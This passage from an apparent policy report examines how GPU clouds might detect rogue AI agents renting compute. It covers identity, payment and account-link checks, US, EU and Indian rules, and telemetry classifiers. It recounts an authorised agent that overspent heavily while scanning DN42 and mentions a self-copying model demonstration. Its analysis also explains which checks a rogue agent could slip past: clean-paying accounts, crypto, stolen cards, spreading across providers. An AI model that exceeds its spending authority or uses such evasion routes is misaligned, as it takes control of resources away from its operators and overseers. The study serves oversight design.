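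Personal agents can rent GPUs too. OpenClaw is a free program that many people leave running all day as an assistant, and users can extend it with add-ons called skills. One of these, ClawHub's *Vast Ai*, lets the agent search for GPUs by model and maximum price, rent one and retrieve the login details. The agent can also check the remaining credit and the hourly cost of everything it has running. It is spending its owner's money, though an agent that monitors its balance might seem to be paying for its own hardware.

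Since November 2026, people have also been able to rent a GPU from inside ChatGPT or Claude. The service, GPU Harness, belongs to Higgsfield rather than to OpenAI or Anthropic (Pereira, 2026, *Can't Afford an Expensive GPU?*). The user connects a Higgsfield account, tells the chatbot which computer to launch and agrees to pay. Prices start below $3.50 an hour. The chatbot can then set up software and do repetitive tasks on the machine.

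Higgsfield designed GPU Harness for 3D and video work, so most of its rentals would not look like language-model inference. The human approval makes it a mild case of an agent acquiring computing power. Higgsfield also connects to OpenClaw and Claude Code for paying subscribers, but it is unclear whether those agents can rent GPUs through it.

The best-documented case of an authorised agent that rented far too much is from May 2026. The agent was trying to scan DN42, a network that hobbyists use to practise running internet infrastructure. Lan Tian, a network engineer who saw the events from DN42's side, published the chat logs in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (2026). An account called JertLinc3522 asked DN42's administrators for help with registration, introduced itself as "a friendly AI agent" and said its user wanted an index of the network. The user had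 given it an Amazon Web Services key that would expire the following week.

The agent decided that the job needed five large servers, each with 48 processor cores and a very fast network connection. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), it then applied its set-up template repeatedly, which duplicated the whole arrangement. About a day later, the user noticed card charges of $6,531.30 and stopped the agent. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894. Members of DN42 thought a $5-a-month server would have been enough.

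The case involved ordinary processors for scanning a network, not GPU inference, so it doesn't show what a rogue agent's GPU use would look like. It does show that an authorised agent can behave in nearly every way a fraud team might associate with a rogue one. The agent rented machines at a speed and scale its user had not expected, planned to scan other people's computers with them and kept expanding its own infrastructure. But a person had given it the account and the task, and could shut it down.

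Even people who read the agent's messages disagreed about what it was. One DN42 member thought its first request did not seem "very agentic" and suspected a scam. Others asked why so many language models had been trying to register lately. Lan Tian recalls that another agent had asked to join about two months earlier, also on its operator's instructions, but never connected to the network.

The evidence for the bill is weaker than the publicity suggests. Logan Kelly, who writes for a company that sells spending controls for agents, points out that the evidence comes from Lan Tian's account and the operator's own reports. The public cannot check the original request or the mailing-list message about the bill.

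### Why signs of an AI operator are losing value

A fraud analyst can measure a sign's usefulness by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the sign appears among rogue agents than among legitimate customers. Suppose 95 percent of rogue agents' accounts show signs of being operated by an AI, such as machines that start within seconds of a price change. If only 1 percent of legitimate accounts show the same signs, the likelihood ratio is 95, and the signs are very informative.

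As more customers let agents manage their accounts, the ratio falls even if rogue agents do not change at all:

| Legitimate accounts with signs of an AI operator | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 95 |
| 10% | 9.5 |
| 50% | 1.9 |

These percentages are invented to show the effect, because GPU clouds don't publish the real ones. The direction of change is fairly clear, though, because Vast.ai, Higgsfield and the makers of OpenClaw skills are all trying to increase the share of customers in the left-hand column. Each customer they add there makes the sign less useful.

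Reacting in seconds and working all night was never a very reliable sign of an agent, because programmers have long used scripts to rent cloud machines, and scripts can do both. According to *Rent GPUs*, agents use the same programming interface as developers, so a request might come from an agent, a script written by a person, or a script written by an agent.

A provider could ask agents to identify themselves, and honest ones might comply, as the agent on DN42 did without being asked. This would mostly help the provider count authorised agents, since a rogue agent could identify itself the same way or say nothing.

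Unlike a rogue agent, an authorised service has a person who opened its account, and the OpenClaw skill tells the agent to ask that person for a key if it does not have one. The key alone proves little, since an agent could be using a stolen one or one that its owner forgot to cancel. To tell these cases apart, the provider has to find out whether anyone will take responsibility for the account.

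## Screening accounts by identity, payment and billing

Account checks are the provider's most direct way to find out whether anyone will take responsibility for a customer, but most exist to check whether the customer will pay. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that providers already use billing records to detect fraud. Fraud against these providers usually means running up a bill on a stolen card or opening one account after another to collect free credit, and a rogue agent may do neither.

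Nobody has measured a likelihood ratio for any of the signals below, because there are no known rogue agents to study. A provider can still calculate a ceiling for each ratio, since the share of rogue agents that show a signal can't exceed 100 percent. Suppose 20 percent of legitimate customers sign up through a virtual private network (VPN), which hides their own internet address behind another company's. If every rogue agent also used a VPN, the ratio would be 100 divided by 20, or 5, and it can't be higher. The 20 percent is an invented figure that a provider could replace with its own.

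The table lists common signals in roughly the order an account would trigger them. Providers seldom publish their exact rules because that would help fraudsters, so the table is based on general practice in online fraud prevention. The entries in the last column are judgements.

| Signal | What it mainly suggests | Legitimate customers who show it | Value for finding a rogue agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
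| Disposable email address | Bulk sign-ups | Privacy-minded users | Low |
| Internet-based phone number | Bulk sign-ups | Travellers, foreign founders | Low |
| Browser under a program's control | Scripted sign-ups | Developers, customers whose agents manage their accounts | Low and falling |
| IP address of a VPN or data centre | A hidden location, or software on a server | Remote workers, VPN users, developers | Low to moderate |
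| Card details that don't match | Stolen payment details | Students with a parent's card, people who have just moved | Low |
| Cryptocurrency | A wish or need to avoid banks | Privacy-minded users, people whose cards foreign merchants refuse | Moderate |
| Large GPU request from a new account | A stolen card, or cryptocurrency mining | Newly funded start-ups, researchers with a deadline | Low |
| Burst of linked accounts | Trial abuse | University classes, hackathons | Moderate, if an agent copies itself within one provider |

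### Sign-up

When a new customer clicks the link in a confirmation email, the provider learns only that a person or program can read that mailbox. Many online services also reject addresses from disposable-mail sites, whose inboxes may last only minutes. This slows down people who open accounts in bulk but does little against an agent that keeps one mailbox for months.

A company email address gives the provider more to check, such as the age of the domain and whether the company appears in a business register. A founder whose company is less than a month old may fail both checks.

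A code sent by text message shows that the customer controls a phone number. The check mainly adds cost for somebody who needs numbers for 500 accounts, and adds little for an agent that wants only one account. Fraud teams tend to distrust numbers from internet calling services, which are easier to get in bulk than SIM cards, but many people who live abroad rely on them.

Device checks record details such as the browser version, screen size and time zone. If the same unusual combination appears on 40 accounts, one machine probably opened them all. These checks can also reveal that a program is controlling the browser. But Vast.ai, which advertises to customers who use agents, can't treat automation as abuse.

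A customer's IP address shows their rough location and type of network. An agent that runs on a rented server will normally connect from a data centre's address, while most people sign up from a home, an office or a phone. But developers often work through remote servers, and an authorised personal agent on a rented server also connects from a data centre's address. A cheap subscription also lets anyone change the address that the provider sees.

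One innocent fact can trigger several of these checks. A founder in Lagos might use a VPN, a Nigerian phone number and her American company's card. The location, phone and card checks would all flag her because she works across borders. Adding these flags to a risk score as three independent warnings would overstate the evidence against her.

### Payment

In a typical card check, the provider asks the customer's bank to approve a small charge and compares the security code and billing address with the bank's records. The bank may also ask the cardholder to confirm the payment in the bank's app. A mismatch suggests that the customer has stolen the card details, but a human thief is as likely to cause one as a program is. Address matching also depends on the bank's country, so a foreign customer with a valid card can fail it.

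Some stolen cards pass every check and are discovered only when the cardholder disputes the charge, often weeks later, whereas Palisade's whole chain of copies took less than three hours.

An AI agent has no legal identity, so a bank should not open an account in its name. If a rogue agent pays by card, the card almost certainly belongs to a person or company. The agent may have stolen the details or persuaded somebody to share them. It may also be using a card that its former operator left on file, and that card would pass every payment check.

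A program can create a cryptocurrency wallet, receive earnings in it and pay from it without a bank or a human account holder. This probably makes cryptocurrency the payment signal most specific to a rogue agent, although there are no data on how much more often rogue agents would use it. Legitimate customers also have good reasons to use it, especially in countries whose cards foreign merchants refuse. Some payment processors verify the payer, so a cryptocurrency payment isn't always anonymous.

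Prepaid credit weakens a provider's commercial reason to check identity, because a customer who pays in advance can't leave an unpaid bill. If the customer pays in cryptocurrency, no bank can reverse the payment either. A new Vast.ai customer can start with $5, which would buy nearly seven hours on an A100 at the marketplace's June price of $0.74 an hour.

### GPU quotas and the first days of use

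The largest clouds generally limit how many GPUs a new account can rent, sometimes to zero, until the customer requests a higher quota. These limits ration scarce hardware and reduce the damage from a stolen credit card. They work best against somebody who wants dozens of GPUs at once, but a rogue agent that needs one A100 would make about the smallest request possible.

Some cloud providers also ask customers what they will use the GPUs for. A rogue agent could truthfully answer "inference with an open-weight model". A reviewer can learn a little more by asking a follow-up question, but language models answer emails well enough that a sensible reply no longer shows that the customer is a person. The review is most likely to delay students and new companies, because they have no billing history to support a request.

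A quota can also apply to total use over time. Ansari describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim in which providers count each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fractions of a regulatory threshold. Providers don't need access to the customer's code or data to do this. The method suits finding large training runs, but one GPU adds at most about 730 chip-hours a month and would never come near such a threshold.

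A thief using a stolen card has reason to hurry, because the card may stop working at any time. Fraud teams therefore look for accounts that rent the most expensive GPUs within minutes of sign-up, increase their spending quickly or try several cards in a row. Legitimate customers can also do the first two, such as a start-up on its launch day or a student near a deadline.

A rogue agent that wanted to keep running would have the opposite incentive, to rent no more than it needed and pay every bill. It might top up its credit in small amounts just before the balance ran out, as a student on a tight budget does.

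### Links between accounts

Accounts that look ordinary on their own can stand out as a group. A provider can compare their payment cards, phone numbers, devices and IP addresses, as well as the login keys and set-up scripts they use on rented machines. A dozen accounts that share a device and each claim a free trial suggest that one person is collecting free credit.

Looking for links between accounts is probably the most useful account check against an agent that copies itself. If each copy opened its own account, the accounts might share a wallet or a set-up script, and they would appear one after another as each copy started the next. The agent could give each copy separate details, but it would have to obtain and maintain a new set for every copy.

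Ordinary groups produce similar links. When a university course begins, 30 students may open accounts on the same campus network within an hour, claim the same credit and paste the same set-up script from the lecturer's notes. A shared script is weak evidence because thousands of unconnected customers copy the same one from a public guide. A shared private login key is much stronger evidence, since strangers should never have the same one.

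The check also covers only the provider's own records, so it would have found little in Palisade's demonstration, which was spread over three clouds. Ansari finds identity checks technically straightforward for a single provider but sees coordination between providers as the difficulty, because a customer refused by one can divide its work among others.

### The account that pays on time

Account screening is least effective against an account that has a valid card in a real company's name, rents one A100 all month, pays about $1,000 and never contacts support. Such an account would pass every check described so far.

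The agent's account would also look safer over time. Fraud teams usually judge their rules by past losses, such as disputed charges and unpaid bills. An account that has caused no loss for six months counts as a good customer in those records, and the provider may raise its quota. If the company had forgotten the agent, or the agent were paying from its own earnings, a fraud model trained on such records would rate the account as low risk when it should flag it. An agent that took over an established customer's account would inherit years of clean history.

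A small bill also attracts little attention from the person paying it. The operator in the DN42 case noticed charges of more than $6,500 within about a day. A company with a large cloud budget might not notice $1,000 a month for years.

A few ordinary events can show whether anyone is still responsible for an account, which most fraud signals do not. Cards expire and need replacing, companies close and disappear from business registers, and administrators leave their jobs, after which messages to their addresses bounce. These events are not specific to AI, and they also affect neglected legitimate accounts. A provider could check deliberately by having a named person reconfirm each long-running rental once or twice a year. There is no evidence on how many rogue agents this would find, but it should at least reveal some that their former operators had forgotten.

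### Strict identity checks and marketplaces that require little

A strict provider could require a government identity document and a live video of the customer's face. For a company, it could verify the registration and the owners. Ansari describes know-your-customer checks for large-scale computing as covering key personnel, stated purpose and beneficial ownership, meaning the people who ultimately own or control a company, regardless of whose name is on the account.

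These checks would probably stop an agent that had no human help and no access to anyone's documents. They would be less effective against an agent that used a stolen identity or paid someone to complete the check, and they would not stop one left running on an account that a real customer had opened and verified.

Strict checks burden both legitimate customers and the provider. People whose documents the software doesn't recognise can't sign up, and privacy-minded users may leave rather than upload a passport. The provider must also protect the identity documents it collects. Manually reviewing the roughly 17,000 RunPod accounts in the earlier estimate of matching customers, at 15 minutes each, would take about 4,250 hours, or more than two years for one full-time employee. Automated checks would be much faster, but they are also the checks a capable agent could most easily deceive.

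Vast.ai presents itself as closer to the other end. Its low entry price and automated rentals suit the hobbyists and students who make up much of the market. They also mean the provider may know little more about a small customer than an email address and a payment record.

Large differences between providers limit what any of them can achieve alone. A rogue agent that fails one provider's document check can try another provider that doesn't have one. The strict provider benefits because the agent is no longer on its machines, but the total number of rogue agents may not fall. Heim and colleagues raise the same problem for countries, since strict oversight in one could push AI activity to another.

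Many services compromise by requiring more proof as a customer spends more, but this works poorly for agent-scale workloads. A threshold of $10,000 a month would miss nearly every agent on one or two GPUs, while a threshold of $500 would include a large share of ordinary customers. Requiring proof after a certain number of continuous GPU-hours would be better targeted because it would spare the student who rents for an evening, but it would still burden every start-up with an always-on endpoint.

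### US law in late 2026

US sanctions forbid companies from serving certain people and places, so providers have reason to screen names and locations. But no general US rule in force appears to require a GPU cloud to verify every customer's identity.

The US government came closest to requiring identity checks for cloud customers in January 2024, when the Commerce Department proposed a rule. Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed in January 2021, had told the department to propose rules under which US cloud providers would verify the identity of foreigners who open or keep accounts (proposal text reproduced by Justia, 2024). The rules would also have covered foreign resellers, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on "Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities" and Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

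These checks would have applied even to a customer renting a single GPU. Cozen O'Connor's *U.S. Department of Commerce Proposes a New KYC Rule* (2024) quotes the definition of a covered service, which includes free trials and any rented computing on which customers can run software they choose, and mentions no minimum size. The checks were meant to verify foreign customers, but a provider can't tell who is foreign without checking everyone to some degree, so American hobbyists would probably have faced questions too. A hosted model endpoint might have fallen outside the definition, because the provider chooses the software.

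According to Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, the proposal also included internal and outside audits, government approval of each provider's identification programme, and civil and criminal penalties. A separate part would have made providers report foreign customers who trained large AI models with potential uses in cyberattacks, but this would not have affected an agent that only ran inference.

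The department does not appear to have finished the rule. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policy, lists it as proposed and not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. By then the government had revoked Executive Order 14110, the 2023 order on AI that supplied part of the proposal's legal basis. The 2021 order behind the identity checks seems to remain in force, since a March 2026 notice (Federal Register, 2026) lists it among the measures taken against foreign cyberattacks.

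There is also little sign that the department plans to return to the rule. *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a summary of the department's latest regulatory agenda by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, does not list the rule as pending, completed or withdrawn. This is weak evidence, since the summary covers only rules that affect international trade. Ansari treats the identity requirement as a "functional precedent", but providers never had to follow the proposed rule, so nobody knows how well it would have worked.

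### The November 2026 rule on remote access

A newer US rule concerns customers' nationality. Since 2009, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had held that export controls did not cover renting out computing power, according to the law-firm alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies that couldn't buy the most advanced American chips could therefore rent them in other countries. BIS restricted some of these rentals with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026.

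Under the new rule, whoever exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that the chips are going to a data centre that gives companies from China, Russia, Iran and certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that data centres abroad that serve these companies must identify their end users, but the rule works less directly than this suggests, because the licence requirement falls on the chip supplier.

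To show that it lacks this knowledge, a seller must obtain information about how the data centre checks its own customers. Those checks must cover whether any customer has owners in the listed countries. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew, unless the seller resolves the doubt before going ahead.

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. According to the National Law Review, that is about 758 H100s or 223 B300s. Eight H100s are roughly 1 percent of it. But the threshold applies to the combined total that a data centre, or a linked group of them, provides to companies from the listed countries, so small customers count too. To work out that total, a foreign GPU cloud may have to ask even customers with one GPU who owns them. The rule's text doesn't cover data centres inside the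 United States.

The rule could therefore increase identity checks at some foreign providers, though it would find a rogue agent only by accident. An agent using a Canadian company's account would satisfy a check on ownership. The details may change. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and data centres already above the threshold have 90 days from the effective date to obtain a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

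Congress may go further with the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled technology as it regulates exports. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). It had not passed the Senate when NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* reported Nvidia's response to the bill. The bill is meant to keep foreign adversaries from using American chips, so it too would lead providers to check a customer's nationality rather than whether a human operator is behind the account.

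### Size thresholds and other countries

Rules written for the largest AI models don't reach an agent-scale workload. The GPU equivalents below are calculations from the H100's rated speed.

| Measure | Status in November 2026 | Size threshold | Would it reach a customer with one to eight GPUs? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US identity checks proposed in 2024 | Apparently still a proposal | None in the definition of covered services | Yes, if the customer is foreign |
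| Cluster reports under Executive Order 14110 | Revoked | 10^20 operations a second, plus fast networking | No, it would take 50,000 to 100,000 H100s |
| US remote-access rule | In force | About 758 H100s, added up across the listed countries' companies | Only through ownership checks outside the United States |
| EU AI Act, extra duties for the most powerful models | In force | 10^25 operations in training | No |

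The EU threshold applies to the computing used to train a model, so it does not cover a customer who only runs inference. Training on one H100 at its full 16-bit speed would take about 320 years to reach it. The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires cloud providers to manage security risks and report serious incidents, but it does not generally require them to verify who rents a GPU. European payment law affects small accounts more in practice, because it requires banks to authenticate the cardholder for many online payments.

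India went further in 2022, when CERT-In, the government's cybersecurity agency, directed cloud and virtual-server providers to record customers' validated names, addresses and contact details, along with the purpose of the rental, and to keep the records for at least five years. The directions set no minimum size. Such a record for the Indian machine in Palisade's demonstration would have listed only the researchers, even after the model copied itself there.

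## What GPU measurements reveal about a workload

Besides checking a customer's identity and payment, a provider can try to classify what the customer's GPUs are doing. In several controlled experiments, researchers could usually tell training from inference when they had the right readings. Finding a rogue agent requires a finer distinction between one customer's inference and another's, which these experiments did not attempt.

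### How readings become a label

NVIDIA's driver keeps basic readings for every GPU, and any program with access to the driver can request them. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine of these readings, collected once a second: how busy the processor and the memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data moving in each direction between the GPU and the rest of the server. Collecting them doesn't slow the customer's job or reveal its code or data.

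A single reading reveals little, so the researchers cut each recording into windows of 5 to 60 seconds and calculated 166 numbers, called features, for each window. Most features are simple statistics such as average power or highest temperature. Others describe the pattern over time, such as whether power rises and falls at regular intervals, how quickly memory fills in the first 30 seconds, and how much of the window the GPU spends idle.

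The features go into a random forest, a set of 400 decision trees. Each tree applies a chain of yes-or-no tests, such as whether average power is above a certain level, and ends at a label. The forest combines the results of all the trees into one answer. The software derives these tests from runs whose labels the researchers already know.

Rahman and Tajdari also describe a two-stage version for practical use. The first stage separates machine learning from other work, such as rendering or cryptocurrency mining, and the second separates training from inference. The second stage ignores absolute levels of power and memory, which keeps it from memorising the particular models and GPUs in the sample.

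### Why training and inference differ physically

Inference consists only of forward passes, in which the model turns its input into an output. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Training therefore uses roughly three times as much energy per token as inference. After the backward pass, an optimizer update changes the parameters. Power usually dips during this update because it mostly moves data in and out of memory. The cycle repeats until training ends.

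Average power isn't enough to tell training from inference, because an inference server can use as much power as a training job by processing more tokens. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100, and in 101 of them the amount of arithmetic per byte of memory traffic fell within the range for training. The classifier therefore also needs data on how these measurements change over time.

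Inference has two phases, and an agent goes through both at every step. During prefill, the model processes many input tokens in parallel, which keeps the GPU's arithmetic units busy and can closely resemble training. During decoding, the model generates one token at a time, and the speed of the GPU's memory limits how fast it can do so.

### How well the classifier separates training from everything else

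Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop card to the 192 GB B200. Their classifier labelled 98.2 percent of time windows correctly as training or not training. Always answering "training" would have been right for about 62 percent of the runs. The classifier recognised 98.9 percent of training and mislabelled 3.06 percent of everything else as training, a rate that would produce more errors across a larger customer base. Five-second windows worked almost as well as 30-second ones.

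Nearly half of the training runs were attempts to disguise training as something else. Disguising the training slows it down but can considerably lower the detection rate.

The method also worked on unfamiliar hardware when the researchers built the classifier from a varied sample of GPUs. Built on eight of the nine GPU models, it correctly labelled at least 99.4 percent of ordinary workloads on the ninth. A classifier built on one gaming card often scored below 50 percent on data-centre GPUs. A marketplace with dozens of card types would therefore need recordings from many of them.

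The study puts all 352 of its inference runs in one class, so it does not test whether a classifier can tell one inference customer from another, as a fraud team would need to. Of those runs, 264 used language models, from the small TinyLlama to DeepSeek-V3. Rahman and Tajdari list inference for many users at once among the workloads they did not try, and a start-up's public chatbot would fall into that category.

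A correct label would still remove some customers from the search. Suppose half of a provider's customers train models. If the error rates held, the label "not training" would apply to about 97 percent of rogue agents and 49 percent of legitimate customers, a likelihood ratio of about 2. Even a perfect classifier would not raise the ratio above 2, because it would leave the other half of the customers in the search, including everyone running inference.

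This would help RunPod's staff, for example, count the accounts that match the profile of a rogue agent, but not work out which of them a rogue agent is using. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on verifying agreements between countries, argues that a similarly coarse measure, the split between training and inference, gives little information about whether somebody is secretly developing or using AI.

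### Measuring the power cable directly

A provider can also measure a GPU's power draw from outside the chip. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cable of one H200 and took about 10 million readings a second. They recorded 1,610 five-second traces, 930 from ordinary workloads and 680 from disguised training. The traces covered 25 kinds of non-AI work and 17 open-weight models with 4 to 21 billion parameters.

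The classifier sorted the ordinary traces into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, compared with 55 percent for always choosing the most common class. When the sampling rate was reduced to about 38,000 readings a second, accuracy was still close to 95 percent.

In Gargiulo and Kulp's main test, the classifier had to recognise training or inference in models it had never seen, and it succeeded by using features that different models share. They did not test whether the traces reveal which model is running, which would require features that differ between models.

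The public dataset contains ten inference traces for each of the 17 models, which would allow a first test of whether a trace identifies the model that produced it. A classifier could be trained on nine traces per model and tested on the tenth. Random guessing would be right about 6 percent of the time. Because the models include three sizes of Qwen3, the test would also show whether the classifier can distinguish models in the same family.

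A high score would need careful interpretation, partly because all the traces come from one GPU. The researchers processed eight texts at a time with most models but four or two with those that used the most memory, so a classifier might recognise the batch size instead of the model. The inference traces also consist of repeated forward passes over 512 tokens and include no decoding, which takes up much of an agent's GPU time.

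### What else could identify the model

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) cites experiments in which other researchers recovered details of a model's design from a GPU's magnetic field, memory traffic, and power and energy counters. These experiments suggest that identification is possible in principle, at least when nobody is trying to prevent it. They do not show that a provider could do it across thousands of rented machines with different settings.

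Kimpson and colleagues also give a simple reason for caution about power:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

A power meter measures only total power, so it can't distinguish 10 trillion operations a second at 20 picojoules each from 20 trillion at 10 picojoules each, since both need 200 watts. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage. The same model could therefore draw different amounts of power at 16 bits and 8 bits, and two different models could draw the same amount.

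Memory use looks like a better clue, because the model's files have to fit on the GPU. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) lists the exact file sizes of four open-weight models compressed the same way. Phi-4-reasoning-plus takes up 9.05 GB and Nemotron-3-Nano 2.84 GB, which would be easy to tell apart. Qwen3.5 9B takes up 5.63 GB and Gemma-4-E4B 5.34 GB. A few thousand tokens of cached text could hide that 0.29 GB difference.

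Common software makes total memory use even less informative. By default, vLLM reserves most of the GPU's memory when it starts and gives its cache whatever the model doesn't need, so a small model and a large one can produce nearly the same reading. A provider might estimate the model's size better by adding up the data moved onto the GPU while the model loads, although readings once a second would give only a rough total.

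More detailed counters can reveal more about a workload, but collecting them can greatly slow it down. Rahman and Tajdari report that Wave, an earlier system, separated families of inference workload with 87 to 93 percent accuracy. It used 24 counters from Nsight Compute, NVIDIA's tool for finding slow parts of a program, and added 1,200 to 5,300 percent to the running time. At that rate, a one-hour job would take 13 to 54 hours, so no provider could run this continuously on customers' machines.

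Those figures come from Rahman and Tajdari, but the sept-usc code repository for *Wave* describes a different task. Wave checks whether a model is above a claimed minimum size or below a claimed maximum, and its tests use claims of 75 and 125 percent of the true size. The 87 to 93 percent may therefore describe how often Wave judged a size claim correctly, rather than how often it recognised a family of workloads. A check with this resolution could probably distinguish a model with 27 billion parameters from one with 122 billion, but it might not distinguish the 27-billion model from one with 30 billion.

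Some proposed checks give the GPU extra work and time the response. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), checks that ran continuously slowed language models noticeably, while a check of what was held in GPU memory had almost no effect on speed. The low-overhead checks tested so far don't identify which model is running.

### If a provider could identify every model

Even if a provider solved all these problems and knew exactly which model each customer was running, the usefulness of that knowledge would depend on how many legitimate customers used the same model as the rogue agent.

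The table starts from the earlier estimate of 17,000 RunPod accounts that run a language model on one to eight GPUs. The percentages are invented. The last column gives the highest possible likelihood ratio, which is the ratio if every rogue agent runs the model in question.

| Legitimate accounts running the model | Accounts left to examine | Highest likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 3,400 | 5 |
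| 5% | 850 | 20 |
| 1% | 170 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 17 | 1,000 |

Popular models, probably including some from the Qwen family, are near the top of the table, so even a perfect match could leave the fraud team with thousands of accounts to check.

The real ratio could be much lower, because the team would have to guess which model a rogue agent prefers. If 20 percent of customers and 40 percent of rogue agents ran the same Qwen model, the ratio would be 2. If rogue agents chose their models the way other customers do, the ratio would be 1, and knowing the model would not help the team identify them.

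An agent might choose a different model because some models refuse harmful tasks, as the larger of Palisade's two Qwen models often did. A version modified to refuse less often might suit it better. But such modification usually changes the values of the parameters without changing their number or arrangement. The modified model does the same arithmetic in the same order as the original, so measuring power, memory and timing would help a provider tell them apart only a little, if at all.

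Identifying the model would be much more useful if it were stolen or unreleased. Only the developer should be running such a model, so a correct match in another customer's workload would be strong evidence of a serious problem. The match would not show whether a human stole the weights or an agent copied its own, but the provider would have good reason to investigate either way.

To find such a model, the provider would first need measurements of it from the developer, who would have to run it on several types of GPU with different settings. The developer might hesitate to share them, since they could reveal the design of a secret model. The model would also need a distinctive design, because a private version of a public model would produce measurements like the public one's. The classifier would need to be extremely accurate, too. If it wrongly matched only one account in 1,000, it would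 still flag 17 of the 17,000.

Finding one copy of a rogue agent could also help a provider find others, even if the agent runs a common model. An agent that copies itself also copies its model, as in Palisade's demonstration. If a provider established that one copy ran a 122-billion-parameter model compressed to 8 bits on two H100s, it could look for rentals that began soon afterwards with the same model, compression and hardware. The model name alone might match hundreds of accounts, but the other details would rule out many of them.

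Existing classifiers might also help by showing that a customer's work has changed. If an agent broke into a machine that had rendered film frames for six months and began running a model there, a classifier could detect the switch to inference without identifying the model. Legitimate customers change their work too, such as when a team finishes training a model and starts running it, but a provider could measure the false-positive rate by counting how often this happens in its own records.

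### Whether the rhythm of GPU load could mark an agent

An agent alternates between using the model and waiting for tools, and GPU readings might show this pattern even if they don't reveal which model is running. In TraceLab, a coding agent's median step produces 214 tokens, which Qwen3.6-27B would take between 1.3 and 8 seconds to write at the speeds vLLM measured. The GPU would then be idle until the tool finished.

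With one reading per second, an eight-second burst would be easy to see, but a burst of just over a second, followed by a half-second tool call, might blend into the next burst. The same agent could therefore show a clear rhythm with slow settings and appear almost continuously active with fast ones.

Power draw might add information that utilisation misses. NVIDIA's main utilisation reading is the share of time the GPU was running anything at all, so one request can push it to 100 percent as easily as 50 can. But 50 requests at once make the GPU do far more arithmetic each time it reads the model from memory, which should normally raise its power draw. A provider might therefore be able to tell a GPU serving one request at a time from one serving a busy public endpoint. That wouldn't distinguish a rogue agent from private chatbots and developers' own coding agents, which also tend to send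 one request at a time.

Rahman and Tajdari's features already include the share of time a GPU is idle and the number of switches between busy and idle. But their measurement windows are too short to show whether the agent ever waits for a person, which is the most promising difference. Those waits usually last more than a minute, so showing that they are missing would take hours, perhaps days, of readings.

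Groups of users or agents would also make the rhythm harder to detect. When 20 people use one endpoint, some are typing while others wait for an answer, so the GPU may never be idle. An agent that divides its work among sub-agents could produce the same steady load.

### The experiment that is missing

A direct test would vary only how the model is used. Researchers could rent identical A100s and run the same model on each, with the same vLLM version and settings. Some machines would serve a private chatbot or a busy endpoint, while others would run a supervised coding agent, an evaluation or an unattended agent. The researchers would record the nine readings for several days and then see whether a classifier could pick out the unattended agents.

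The comparisons would probably differ greatly in difficulty. These expectations follow from how the workloads operate, and nobody has measured them.

| Unattended agent compared with | Difference that might show | Expected difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private chatbot | Short tool pauses in place of reading and typing | Moderate |
| Busy endpoint | Lower power while active, and more idle gaps | Moderate |
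| Supervised coding agent | No long waits for a person | High, and needs hours of readings |
| Evaluation run | Perhaps only how long the work continues | Very high |
| Authorised unattended agent on the same task | None | Impossible from these readings |

The last row follows from the fact that GPU readings don't depend on who authorised the work. A staged rogue agent's readings could differ from an authorised agent's only if it behaved differently, for example by spending its time looking for paid work or another machine to rent. Researchers would have to vary the tasks of both agents, or the classifier might appear to detect the rogue agent when it had only learned to recognise the task.

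The split between training and test data would matter too. If windows from one user's session appeared in both, the classifier could score well by recognising that user. Rahman and Tajdari avoided this by keeping all the windows from a run on the same side of the split. A test for agents should go further and hold out whole users, agent programs and models. It should also include some customers who change their settings halfway through, as real customers do.

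The researchers should report how many staged agents the classifier finds when it flags, say, one legitimate customer in 1,000. Accuracy would be a poor measure because rogue agents are presumably rare, so a classifier that never flagged anybody would be almost perfectly accurate. Measuring a false-positive rate as low as one in 1,000 takes a large sample. If a classifier flagged none of 3,000 legitimate customers, the researchers could say with 95 percent confidence that its true false-positive rate was below about 0.1 percent.

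One day of readings from each of 3,000 A100s would cost between $53,000 and $100,000 at the June prices quoted earlier. The sample has to include 3,000 different patterns of use, so replaying one developer's work 3,000 times would not count. A provider that already collects these readings could run this part of the test on its own customers for much less, if its contracts allow it. It would need outside help only with the staged agents.

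A smaller study would still be worth doing. Running twenty machines for a week would cost about $2,500 to $4,700 and could show whether any rhythm persists when the model or software settings change. If a classifier failed even with identical machines and cooperative users, there would be little reason to pay for the larger test.

### Which providers can read the measurements

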